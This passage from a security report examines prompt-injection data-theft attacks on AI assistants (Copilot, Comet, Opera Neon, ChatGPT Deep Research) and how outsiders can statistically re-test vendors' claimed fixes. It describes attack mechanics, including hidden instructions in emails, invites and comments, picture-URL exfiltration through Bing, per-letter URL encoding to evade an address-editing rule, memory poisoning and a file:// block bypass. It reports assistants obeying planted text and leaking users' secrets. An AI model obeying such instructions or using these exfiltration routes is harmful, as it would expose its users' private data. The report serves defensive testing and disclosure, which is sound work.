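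Cato said it knew of no affected customers. When Infosecurity Magazine published its report, only the code interpreter flaw had a public CVE record. The other two CVE numbers were still marked "reserved", so customers had to rely on Cato's account and the press for all information about those flaws. Microsoft may have needed more time, as it had patched them less than a month earlier.

### Which routes closed and which moved

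ReLeak is the latest in a series of Copilot attacks that goes back to January 2025. The table orders them by the date the finder reported them to Microsoft, where that date is public. The dates for Reprompt, the earlier one-click attack on consumer Copilot, come from The Next Web.

| Attack | Entry route | Exit route | Reported | Patched | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Picture, relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025, on weak authority | 11 June 2025 |
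| Reprompt (consumer Copilot) | Clicked link | Request to the attacker's server | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | Clicked link; web page for the memory attack | Request to the attacker's server | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked link | Picture, relayed by Bing | Not stated | By 4 June 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, pictures | Email | Picture, relayed by Bing (Teams in one report) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
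| ReLeak, documents | Email | Link in a stored file, opened by Microsoft's servers | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Direct connection from the code interpreter | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December, before Microsoft patched Reprompt in January, so CoSnitch can't show that someone defeated that patch. The publication dates can mislead here, because CoSnitch became public seven months after the patch and both attacks began with a link that carried a prompt. The patch was still narrow, because Microsoft already knew of the second attack through a link when it fixed the first, and the second stayed open until August.

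SearchLeak and ReLeak are better evidence of a fix that didn't last. Microsoft announced on 4 June that it had "fully mitigated" SearchLeak. Eight to eleven weeks later, Cato reported ReLeak, which, on most accounts, also sent a picture request through Bing. Microsoft may have repaired only Copilot's handling of the query or the safeguard that ran too late. Its statement about SearchLeak would then have been true, but the next attacker could still have used Bing. Or Microsoft may have restricted Bing, and Cato found another Bing function that fetches pictures.

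The fix for the Teams relay may have held. Unless Fadilpašić is right about ReLeak, none of the later attacks in the table used the relay. This is weak evidence, because a researcher needs only one working way to get data out and has no reason to try the others. For example, Johann Rehberger got data out of Copilot in October 2025 through a font URL, so he had no need to find out whether Teams would also have worked.

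The clearest failure is email, which was an open entry route at the start of the series and still was eighteen months later, although Microsoft had presumably improved its filter in the meantime. Over the same period, the exit routes expanded from pictures to include fonts, stored files and running code. The last two depend on Copilot's ability to create documents and run programs, which customers want. Cato's researchers note that the same weakness gains more exit routes as Copilot gains more ways to act.

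### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

In April 2025, two months before EchoLeak became public, mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argued that vendors and researchers are wrong to treat successful prompt injections as vulnerabilities. According to the essay, blocking a particular prompt does little to protect users because someone will find another, often on the same day. It argues that announcing a fix makes matters worse by creating "an illusion of security", which leads defenders to relax even though the agent can still do anything for an attacker that it can do for its user.

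The essay calls the weakness a design choice. A vendor that lets an agent browse freely or use a computer has accepted more risk in return for a more capable agent. Customers can judge that choice only if they see what can go wrong, and private reporting keeps this from them. The essay suggests treating hostile prompts like malware instead. Researchers share malware samples publicly so that everyone can defend themselves, rather than reporting each new virus to Microsoft in confidence as a flaw in Windows. Nobody claims to have fixed malware by adding one file to a blocklist.

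The history of Copilot's input filter supports the central claim, but the comparison with malware is weaker than it looks. Security teams share a malicious file's hash, a kind of fingerprint, and other companies can add it to their scanners. A hostile prompt has no useful fingerprint, because an attacker can change a few words and keep the same effect. Copilot's customers also can't add a rule to Microsoft's filter. Publishing a working prompt while the exit route was still open would let them search their mail for it, but it would help attackers more.

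One reply to the claim that nothing can be fixed is that a vendor can use a fixed rule to remove the way for data to get out. This is one of the three parts of the "lethal trifecta", which Willison (2025) applies to EchoLeak in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Once it is removed, the attacker gains nothing by rewording the email. For example, a code interpreter with no network connection can't send data to an outside server, even if the model does everything the attacker asks. While blocking a prompt stops one attack, a change like this stops a whole set of them, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

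The essay allows for this. It acknowledges that vendors make mistakes and that disclosure helps when a flaw can be fixed, and it says reports should concern "the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt". Bing's place on the list of permitted servers is part of that architecture. The two positions therefore agree about individual prompts and exit routes, but they differ on whether a vendor can close enough exit routes to make an assistant safe when it can still be tricked.

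On the evidence so far, Microsoft hasn't closed every route by which data can leave Copilot. In principle, it could list every component that can contact an outside server and restrict them all, but customers would lose some features, such as previews of web pages and pictures from other sites. Closing these routes also wouldn't stop attacks that don't need one, such as an email that makes Copilot give Anna a false price. In CoSnitch, hostile instructions entered Copilot's long-term memory and, as TechRadar reports, would have survived a change of password. For a narrow assistant that reads documents and returns plain text, the vendor could probably close every exit route and keep the product useful.

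### When "fixed" is the right word

A vendor can fairly call a particular route "fixed" if a rule now blocks it whatever the attacker writes, the rule applies everywhere the product runs, and no permitted service can pass the data on. Removing network access from the code interpreter would qualify, as would stopping Bing from fetching addresses supplied by Copilot, or running the SearchLeak safeguard before the browser receives any of the answer. Each of these repairs could still contain a mistake, as Microsoft's sandbox did, but a tester could then show that the vendor's claim was false.

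If a vendor improves its filters, changes the system prompt or trains the model further, it can only call the vulnerability "mitigated", however well these changes work, because an attacker may still find a wording that succeeds. A confirmation step is also only a mitigation, because it depends on someone reading the question. Blocking a single command or link format fixes the use of that command or format, but it only mitigates the data theft if an attacker can get the same data another way.

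A vendor that claims a fix should also say what it fixed. "We fixed the picture route through Bing" can be true, and outsiders can test it. "We fixed ReLeak" would be true only if all three exit routes were closed, and a reader might wrongly take it to mean that emails can no longer instruct Copilot. Microsoft used the phrase "fully mitigated" without specifying what it had mitigated.

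## How outsiders can test a claimed fix

Suppose the vendor of Anna's assistant announces that it has closed the picture route, and the researcher who reported the stranger's email wants to check. Resending the email takes a minute, but if nothing happens, the researcher still won't know why. A useful re-test takes more work, much of which has to be done before the vendor changes anything.

### Measuring the attack while it still works

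The researcher needs a test account to act as the victim's account and a server that records every request it receives. The account should contain an invented secret, such as a price that appears nowhere else, so that if the secret appears in the server's log, it must have come from the account. Using a test account and invented data also protects real people. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI accepts reports under its safety bounty programme only if the victims' accounts are test accounts owned by the researcher.

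For each trial, the researcher records the product, version, date, region and type of account (free, paid or company). The region matters because a vendor may offer different features in different countries or release a change in one country first. Longpre and colleagues' reporting form also has space for statistical evidence and a session identifier, which the vendor can use to find the conversation in its own logs.

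The researcher then runs the attack, say, 50 times, each time in a new conversation with the assistant's memory switched off, and records whether the assistant found the email, whether its answer included the picture's address, and whether the server received the secret. Suppose that before the vendor announces a fix, 30 of the 50 answers contain the address and all 30 lead to a request. If 30 of 50 answers still contain the address after the announcement but no requests arrive, the vendor has probably blocked the requests but left the model as easy to steer as before. If the address has disappeared from the answers too, the vendor may have improved the input filter, retrained the model or started removing such addresses.

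A researcher who reports the flaw after one success and does no more testing has no baseline for judging the fix. With a hosted service, it is usually too late to get one after the vendor acts, because the old version is no longer available.

Some vendors give finders a reason to measure how often an attack works. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts reports of prompt injection and data theft only if the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify how many trials a finder needs. Ten successes in 20 trials would meet the threshold, but an attack that works only 40% of the time could easily produce the same result. To be reasonably sure of meeting the threshold, a finder would want at least 15 successes in 20 trials, because an attack that works half the time would reach 15 in only 2% of 20-trial runs.

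The threshold also affects re-tests, because an attack that still works may no longer qualify for a reward if a vendor's change lowers its success rate from, say, 60% to 40%.

### Repeating and varying the attack

After the announcement, the researcher repeats the reported attack with the same text, the same type of account and the same question from the victim. If the attack fails, the researcher tries variants, changing one part at a time.

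First, the researcher can reword the email and leave everything else alone. If the attack still works, the vendor probably set a filter to recognise the original wording. Next, the researcher can put the original text in a shared document or a calendar invitation, which tests whether the vendor protected only email. Finally, the researcher can keep the original email and change how the data gets out, for example by asking for a link instead of a picture, or for a picture relayed by another permitted server. Changing several parts at once may produce a working attack sooner, but makes it harder to tell which part of the defence failed.

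Variants of the attack need a baseline too. If a reworded email didn't work before the change, its failure afterward isn't evidence of a fix. A careful researcher therefore writes and tests the variants before the vendor makes the change.

The researcher should run the whole set again some weeks later, and again whenever the vendor announces a new model. A vendor can withdraw a change that caused problems for customers, and a new model may be easier to fool than the old one. The researcher has to keep the emails, documents and settings exactly the same so that the results can be compared.

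### Ruling out other explanations

The attack may have stopped working for reasons that don't protect Anna. Each possible reason needs a control, which is an extra test whose result would differ if that were why the attack stopped working.

| Other explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor restricted the test account | Use an account that has never carried an attack | The attack works on the new account only |
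| The vendor blocked the researcher's server | Use a server with a new domain name | The attack works with the new domain |
| A filter recognises certain phrases | Reword the attack, and put the old phrases in a harmless email | The reworded attack works, or the assistant ignores the harmless email |
| The change has reached only some users | Test several accounts and regions within the same hour | Some accounts leak and others don't |
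| The vendor replaced the model for other reasons | Measure how often the assistant obeys a harmless planted instruction | Obedience falls along with the attack's success rate |
| The test itself is broken | Open the picture's address by hand, and ask the assistant about the email | The log stays empty, or the assistant can't find the email |

Repeating the test from another account as a control can cause trouble with the vendor. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A banned researcher who opens a new account may break the rules again, and OpenAI's programme treats a way of evading bans as itself a flaw. It is safer to set up several accounts before testing starts, or to have a colleague repeat the test.

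During a staged rollout, in which the vendor releases a change to a growing share of users, a researcher who tests too early may conclude that the vendor did nothing, while one who tests a single account that already has the change may conclude that everyone is safe. Testing more accounts reduces the second risk, but running more trials on the same account doesn't. If the change has reached 80% of accounts, a randomly chosen account has an 80% chance of having it. The chance that 14 randomly chosen accounts all have it is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, so testing 14 accounts would probably reveal that the rollout is incomplete.

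An unrelated model update is harder to rule out, because many hosted products don't show which model is running. To check for one, the researcher sends the harmless instruction, an email telling the assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple", and counts how often it obeys. Suppose it obeyed in 60% of trials before the announcement and still does, while the picture attack's success rate has dropped from 60% to zero. A more resistant model would have reduced both rates, so the vendor must have changed something that affects pictures. If both rates have dropped, the cause is probably a new model or a better filter. Anna is safer either way, but if the cause was the model, her protection could disappear with the next update.

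### How many failures are enough

Even with good controls, the attack may fail by chance. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability that n attempts in a row all fail is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the attack worked 10% of the time before the announcement and the vendor has changed nothing, the probability of 20 failures in a row is

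0.9²⁰ = 0.12.

Testing a fix takes far more trials if the original attack rarely worked. If an attack worked 10% of the time, about one researcher in eight would see it fail 20 times in a row even without a fix, and it takes 29 trials to bring that chance below 5%. If the attack worked half the time, five trials are enough, because 0.5⁵ is about 0.03.

With no baseline, the researcher can still work out which success rates are hard to reconcile with the result. The usual choice is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. For 20 trials,

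(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 1 − 0.861 = 0.139,

or about 14%. This doesn't mean that the attack works 14% of the time, and the true rate may well be zero. It means that 20 trials are too few to rule out a rate of, say, 10%.

To bring the bound down to 1%, the researcher sets p to 0.01 and solves for n:

0.99ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1,

which means 299 clean trials. There is a convenient shortcut called the rule of three. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

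| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 1% may sound harmless, but emails cost almost nothing to send. If an attacker makes 500 independent attempts at that rate, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.0066 = 0.993.

On average, five of the 500 would work. For an attack that steals passwords or keys, one may be enough.

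A serious re-test of 300 trials takes 15 hours by hand at three minutes per trial, so most researchers would want to automate it.

If one trial in 20 succeeds, the researcher has shown that the attack still works, and the upper bound on its success rate rises from 14% to about 22%. But if the attack succeeded 12 times in 20 before the change, the vendor has still made it much less reliable. The researcher should publish both counts, because a summary such as "the fix failed" or "the fix mostly works" would leave out either the improvement or the successful theft.

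### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but repeated tests of an assistant often aren't. A filter may classify the same email the same way every time, in which case 300 trials with that email test only one filtering decision. Trials on one account also share its settings, region and place in a rollout, and trials from one afternoon may all use the same version of the model.

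Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem, which gives a rough idea of the damage. If a researcher runs n trials in batches of m, and ρ measures how similar the results within a batch are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the trials are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 trials, with 30 on each of ten accounts, and a ρ of 0.2:

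300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 300 / 6.8 = 44.

If 300 clean trials are equivalent to only 44 independent ones, the upper bound is 6.6%, not 1%. Spreading the same 300 trials over 30 accounts, ten on each, raises the effective number to 107 and lowers the bound to 2.8%. If results within a batch were always identical, 300 trials on ten accounts would count as only ten.

The researcher can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because when every trial fails, the results look the same whether or not the trials were independent. The baseline can help, since it includes successes as well as failures. If the baseline attack worked on every attempt on Monday and none on Tuesday, the results within a day were strongly correlated. The best precaution is to spread the trials over accounts, days and regions, and to publish the number of each.

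### One prompt and all the others

Repeating one prompt, however many times, can't show that other prompts fail. It only tests whether the model's response to the same words varies. A differently phrased email might work 80% of the time even after the original has failed 10,000 times.

A researcher can test a sample of wordings instead. If 60 rewordings all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share that work, provided the 60 are a random sample and the researcher tries each often enough to trust its result. But the bound only covers wordings produced in the same way, and an attacker may use a method the researcher never considered. For a filter or a retrained model, then, a researcher can report only that a certain number of attempts, made by a certain method, all failed.

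Where the vendor claims to have closed an exit route with a fixed rule, the researcher can test the fix much better, because there is no need to trick the model. The researcher asks the assistant, as its legitimate user, to display a picture from an outside server. If the browser blocks the picture however the request arrives, rewording the hostile email won't help an attacker. The researcher then has to check the picture formats and permitted servers, which is tedious but finite. Some trials should still use the hostile email, in case the product treats pictures requested by a user differently from those requested by an email.

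### Installed tools and hosted services

With an installed tool, the researcher may be able to keep the old version and compare it with the new one. To test Anthropic's repair in Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocked access to several system files, the researcher could install that version on one computer and the previous version on another, point both at the same model and alternate the trials. If only the old version leaks the key, the change in the program must be responsible, since both versions used the same model on the same afternoon. If neither leaks it, the vendor has changed something on its servers, or the test was faulty.

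This comparison replaces most of the controls in the table, including the difficult one for model updates. It also lets the researcher recover the lost baseline by measuring the attack's success rate on the old version after the fix has come out. It doesn't work if the vendor forces every copy to update or stops its servers from accepting old versions.

Where the code is public, the researcher can also read the commit, which records exactly which lines changed. If the commit blocks a list of files, the researcher can look for files missing from the list and may find a variant that hundreds of trials would miss. But the commit only covers the part of the product that runs on the user's computer, so it can't show how the model on the vendor's server will respond to a new email.

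For a hosted service, nothing comparable exists. As Longpre and colleagues note, outsiders may not be able to reproduce a flaw after the vendor fixes it, so a researcher who arrives late can't even confirm that the original attack worked.

Outsiders can still see some things, such as the browser's list of permitted servers, which arrives in the response headers (technical information sent with the page). A researcher who saved the list before the announcement can compare it with the new one. If Bing is gone from the list, the vendor has made a change that doesn't depend on wording. If Bing is still there, the vendor may have restricted Bing itself, which wouldn't appear in the list. Johann Rehberger found that Copilot's list varied between applications, so the researcher needs a copy from each one.

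Documentation can help date a change to a product. To study vendors' bounty policies, Piao and colleagues collected old copies from the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms, used a script to find the passages that had changed, and identified 205 changes that involved AI. A researcher could do the same with a product's help pages, where a new setting or warning may appear around the time of a fix. This evidence is indirect because a company can update its help pages months before or after it changes the product.

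Beyond that, outsiders have only the assistant's behaviour and the vendor's word.

### Who can check what

Longpre and colleagues distinguish first-party evaluation, which a company does itself, from second-party evaluation by people it hires and third-party evaluation by independent outsiders. An auditor the vendor appoints is a second party. Finders, customers and independent laboratories are all outsiders, but they can check different things.

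| | Can check | Usually can't check | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original finder | Whether the exact attack still works, and how often compared with before | The vendor's servers, or other customers' settings | Gains publicity from a failed fix, and may have agreed to keep quiet |
| Customer | Whether its own set-up is exposed, and what its own logs recorded | The exact attack, unless the finder shares it | Sees only one configuration |
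| Independent laboratory | Hundreds of trials over many accounts, regions and variants | The earlier success rate, unless the finder measured it | Needs the vendor's permission |
| Vendor-appointed auditor | Code, deployment records, old versions and logs of past activity | Anything the vendor leaves out of the assignment | The vendor pays, and may control publication |

The finder is best placed to check whether the reported attack has stopped. Testing how far the protection extends is better suited to a laboratory. If the finder hands over the emails, the variants and the baseline, the laboratory can also repeat the original test without relying on the finder's account or reputation.

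A customer can test the fix with the company's real configuration, which neither the vendor nor the researcher has. An administrator can create a test mailbox with invented secrets and the company's usual settings, run the attack against it, and check whether the attack leaves a trace in the company's logs. This also shows whether those logs would have recorded an earlier attack.

An auditor can run the old and new versions of a hosted service side by side, as an outsider can with an installed tool. The auditor can also check deployment records to confirm that the change reached every server. The public benefits from these checks only if it learns the results. OpenAI requires people accepted into its programme for testing its models for biological risks to sign a non-disclosure agreement. That is understandable for dangerous biology, but similar terms for an ordinary security audit would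 leave customers with another assurance they can't examine.

Testers and vendors are likely to disagree about results, because a vendor can always object that a test used the wrong settings or too few trials. Longpre and colleagues describe one way to handle such disputes, which organisers tried at the DEF CON 32 security conference. Participants received documents stating what a model was for and which flaws counted, and submitted reports with statistical evidence. An independent panel settled disagreements. A re-test of a commercial assistant could work similarly if the vendor and the researcher agreed in advance what would count as a failure.

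### Permission to test

A researcher who attacks only their own account may still break a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since October 2025, bind anyone who uses Claude's consumer products to the company's acceptable use policy. Sending hundreds of hostile emails to an assistant can look like misuse, even if the only secret at risk is a made-up price.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that AI developers often claimed in their documentation to support independent research without clearly stating when they would allow testing. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but many researchers still hesitated to test its products. Loose enforcement doesn't help researchers much in planning tests, since a company can become stricter at any time.

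A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. *Safe Harbor*, a model clause that companies can copy into their policies, authorises research under anti-hacking laws and laws against bypassing technical protections. It also suspends terms of service that would interfere with the research and excuses accidental violations made in good faith.

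Piao and colleagues found such promises in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't. That works out to about 54 of the 264 companies they studied. Some policies also exclude people from certain countries, which makes it harder to test a fix across regions.

OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd, as they stood in 2025, authorise testing that follows the policy. The safe harbour also covers research on the model's behaviour, though most such findings earn no reward. Researchers may use only their own accounts, must not disrupt the service, and must keep the details of a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. If a re-test shows that a fix has failed, customers may therefore continue to trust it for another three months.

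Researchers in the United States face less risk of criminal charges than they used to. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department announced four years ago that it would no longer charge good-faith researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

HackerOne's 2022 safe harbour covers good-faith work on security flaws, which should include an attack that steals data. It may not cover the "pineapple" test, which a careful researcher needs as a control but which many vendors wouldn't count as a security flaw. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research that explicitly covers the testing of model behaviour, unintended outputs and robustness.

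The AI safe harbour still has limits that matter for re-tests. Companies have to opt in to it, and doing so doesn't change which products a programme covers. According to HackerOne, new programmes get only the older safe harbour by default. The record of a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed shows the older protection switched on and no setting for the newer one. Anthropic now directs reports to a different programme, so a researcher would have to check the terms there.

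The promise applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, but attacks on assistants often pass through other companies' services. In Comment and Control, the instructions reached Anthropic's and Google's agents through GitHub, and a promise from either company wouldn't have bound GitHub. Companies that adopt the new safe harbour agree to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work, but this protects researchers less than the third party's own consent would. Similarly, when testing involves MCP, a standard way of connecting assistants to outside tools, OpenAI requires testers to obey the terms of any other company involved.

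A re-test that finds no flaw may fall outside a vendor's safe harbor. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects research "reported to us while this program is active". A researcher whose attack fails 300 times has no flaw to report and might not write to the vendor, in which case the statement, read strictly, wouldn't cover the work. Reporting the negative result is safer, and it also lets the vendor confirm that the trials reached the repaired system.

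HackerOne advises researchers to clear up doubtful cases before they start testing. For a re-test, that means telling the vendor roughly how many trials to expect, at what speed and on which dates. But a vendor that knows which accounts will be used could give them special protection, even by accident, for example if an engineer adds them to an early rollout. To reduce this risk, the researcher can ask permission to use a certain number of accounts and name them only after the test.

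## What re-tests of claimed fixes have found

In the summer of 2025, the browser maker Brave tested a fix by Perplexity three times and changed its verdict twice. The fix was for a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose built-in assistant can open pages, click and type for the user.

### Three verdicts on Comet

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack in which the attacker hides instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user asks Comet to summarise the page, Comet looks up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requests a one-time login code, reads the code in the user's Gmail and posts both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the user's Perplexity account.

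Brave reported the flaw in Perplexity's Comet on 25 July. Perplexity introduced a fix on 27 July, which Brave found incomplete a day later. Brave tested again on 13 August and concluded that the flaw "appears to be patched". After publishing its account on 20 August, Brave tested Comet further and updated the post to say that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here". But Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land.

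Brave doesn't say whether the original comment had started working again or whether its researchers had found a variant. If the original worked, the August result may have been luck, or Perplexity may have withdrawn part of the change. If only a variant worked, Perplexity had stopped the reported attack but little else, and its statement was true in a narrow sense. Brave doesn't say how many trials it ran in each of the three tests, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Brave is also building a rival assistant, so a repeat by someone without a competing product would be stronger evidence.

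On 1 October, Brave reported another way to attack Comet. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes faint blue text on a yellow background that a person would hardly notice. If the user took a screenshot of the page and asked Comet about it, Comet read the text and followed its instructions. This doesn't show that the August fix had failed, because a defence that checks a page's text may miss words inside an image. But Brave had blamed the first attack on Comet's failure to separate the user's instructions from the page's content, and that cause evidently remained. The disclosure timeline ends with publication on 21 October and records neither a fix nor a re-test.

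### A block on local files

Comet also provides a much better example of a repair that held. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attack begins with a calendar invitation that looks normal at the top but has instructions below many empty lines. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the instructions send it to the attacker's website, which directs it to the files on the user's computer. Comet finds one containing passwords and sends its contents to the attacker in a web address.

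Zenity reported this on 22 October 2025. Perplexity's main fix was a rule in the browser's code that stops the assistant from opening any address beginning with "file://", the prefix for files on the user's computer. Users can still open such addresses themselves. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity asked Zenity to check the rule. Four days later, Zenity replied that the rule blocked the original attack, but that the assistant could still reach the files if another prefix, normally used to view a page's source code, came before "file://". Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked.

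This is fairly strong confirmation, because Zenity had already defeated one version of the rule and knew where to look for gaps in the next. Zenity doesn't report how many trials it ran, but that matters less here than it did for Brave's tests, since the rule blocks the address regardless of the invitation's wording. A third way of writing the address, which nobody has tried, might still get past the rule.

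The confirmation covers only local files. Comet still has to read calendar invitations and can still visit outside websites. Perplexity also made Comet ask for approval more often before sensitive actions, which Zenity calls a "soft boundary". An attacker who wanted something from the user's webmail rather than local files would face this softer defence, which Zenity doesn't report testing separately.

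In another Comet case, outsiders found that an attack had stopped working, although the vendor denied that there was a flaw. The security company SquareX reported that a hidden interface in Comet could run commands on the user's computer. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* reports that Perplexity called the claims "entirely false" and argued that an attack would need developer mode, the user's consent and a manual installation. SquareX answered that other researchers had repeated the attack and that Perplexity had silently updated Comet afterwards. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that the update disabled the interface, which closed the route "for the time being". Perplexity hadn't documented the change publicly, so users had no assurance that a later version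 would keep it.

### Five hours in Opera Neon

Brave found a similar flaw in Opera Neon, another browser with an assistant. Invisible instructions in a web page could make the assistant leak the email address on a user's Opera account when the user asked for a summary. In their published accounts, both companies report that the fix worked.

Opera put its fix into production at 22:17 UTC on 20 October 2025, and Brave's researchers confirmed at 03:29 the next morning that their demonstration no longer worked. Chaikin and Sahib write in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that they published only after verifying the fix, but their timeline uses the more cautious phrase "appears to be patched". They had written the same about Comet a week before they had to correct that statement.

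Opera's own figures make this confirmation look weak. Its engineers could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time, which Opera gives as one reason for rating the risk as low. But an unreliable attack is also hard to re-test. If Brave's success rate was the same and Brave tried five times after the update, all five attempts would have failed with probability

0.9⁵ = 0.59

even if Opera had changed nothing. As the arithmetic of trials showed, it takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Brave's attack may have worked far more often in its own hands than in Opera's, in which case a few failures would be enough. Neither company gives Brave's success rate or the number of attempts.

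### ShadowLeak and the first remedy

The security company Radware published a rough baseline for ShadowLeak, its attack on ChatGPT. The attack targeted Deep Research, an agent that searches the web or the user's mailbox and writes a report. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked Deep Research about the inbox, the agent collected personal details from other messages and added them to a web address on the attacker's server. OpenAI's servers requested that address, so the request left no trace on the network of the victim's employer.

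Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that the simplest version of the attack worked about half the time in repeated runs. It worked more often when the email sounded urgent and the attacker's address looked like a staff directory used for compliance checks. Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent* reports that, after long trial and error, Radware reached a "100% success rate" by having the agent encode the stolen data as a supposed security measure.

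Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August, but accounts differ on whether it told anyone then. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw. Radware's timeline, reproduced in Security Affairs' *ShadowLeak*, lists the August fix with the note "No communication to us" and dates OpenAI's acknowledgement to 3 September. Radware is the better source on what it was told. Researchers who aren't told about a fix have to keep repeating the attack to find out when it stops working.

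SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reports that Radware confirmed ShadowLeak had stopped working. This result is more convincing than the one for Opera Neon because the attack's earlier success rate was high. Radware also told SecurityWeek that it believed a "fairly large threat surface" remained undiscovered. On 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a new attack to OpenAI.

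### ZombieAgent

To stop attacks like ShadowLeak, OpenAI had prohibited ChatGPT from changing web addresses. ChatGPT could still open an address exactly as it found it, but it couldn't leak a stolen name or price by adding it to the end, even if instructed to.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the new attack got around this. The attacker prepares a separate address for each letter and digit and lists them all in the email. ChatGPT finds the secret and opens the matching addresses in order. To send the name "Anna", it opens the address for A, then the one for N twice, then the one for A again. ChatGPT never changes an address, so it obeys OpenAI's rule, and the attacker reads the name from the order of the requests.

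In practice, requests can arrive out of order. Radware solved this by preparing a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. With 26 letters and 10 digits, a block of ten characters needs

(26 + 10) × 10 = 360

addresses, plus some for spaces. This is clumsier than ShadowLeak, which could send everything in one request, but a program can write the list in an instant.

The first remedy was a fixed rule against editing addresses, and as far as Radware reports, ChatGPT obeyed it. OpenAI had assumed that the data would be inside the address. ZombieAgent conveys the data through the choice of address, with one address for each letter, and the rule doesn't restrict that choice. Johann Rehberger had described this method in 2023, so a tester who tried the published variants in August 2025 could have found the gap before Radware did.

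ZombieAgent also got past two rules that protected ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, and from opening an attacker's addresses if they came from memory. In Radware's attack, a hostile file shared by the user caused ChatGPT to store an instruction to read a certain email and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. ChatGPT then used memory before Gmail, which the first rule allowed, and took the addresses from the email, which the second rule allowed. The attack could therefore continue in new chats after the user had shared the file once.

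On 29 September, Radware sent OpenAI an improved version of the attack with a claimed success rate of 100%. Bugcrowd reproduced it the next day. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware's account is good evidence that the first fix was too narrow. Its timeline ends without a re-test of the second fix, so it doesn't show whether that one worked.

### OpenAI's stricter rule

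OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published six weeks later, describes a stricter rule. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, a program that records public pages, has already found that exact address. The crawler can't access users' conversations, so an address made up to carry Anna's price wouldn't be in its records. If an address isn't in those records, ChatGPT looks for another website or warns the user.

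This rule is better because it covers addresses that the attacker prepares as well as those that ChatGPT edits. It doesn't completely rule out the ZombieAgent method. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger points out that anyone with a large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for one per letter and digit. OpenAI discusses the same weakness in its technical paper. Rehberger suggests preventing the assistant from opening the same address twice in a session. An attacker with one page per letter then couldn't spell "Anna", but a bigger website would provide spare pages for the repeated letters.

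Rehberger says he hadn't tested the feature recently, so his objection is an argument about the design, not a re-test. He did test OpenAI's earlier fix for the original picture attack on ChatGPT. He reported that attack in early 2023, and OpenAI introduced a check on addresses that December. He later found ways around the check, and Mac and iPhone apps that didn't have it at all. Further changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had presented. This independently confirms that OpenAI closed some known routes, more than two years after his first report.

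He also worries that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know about the new rule and may build features without it. OpenAI lists the places where it applies the check, including page visits in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. A tester could try the same address in each product on the list.

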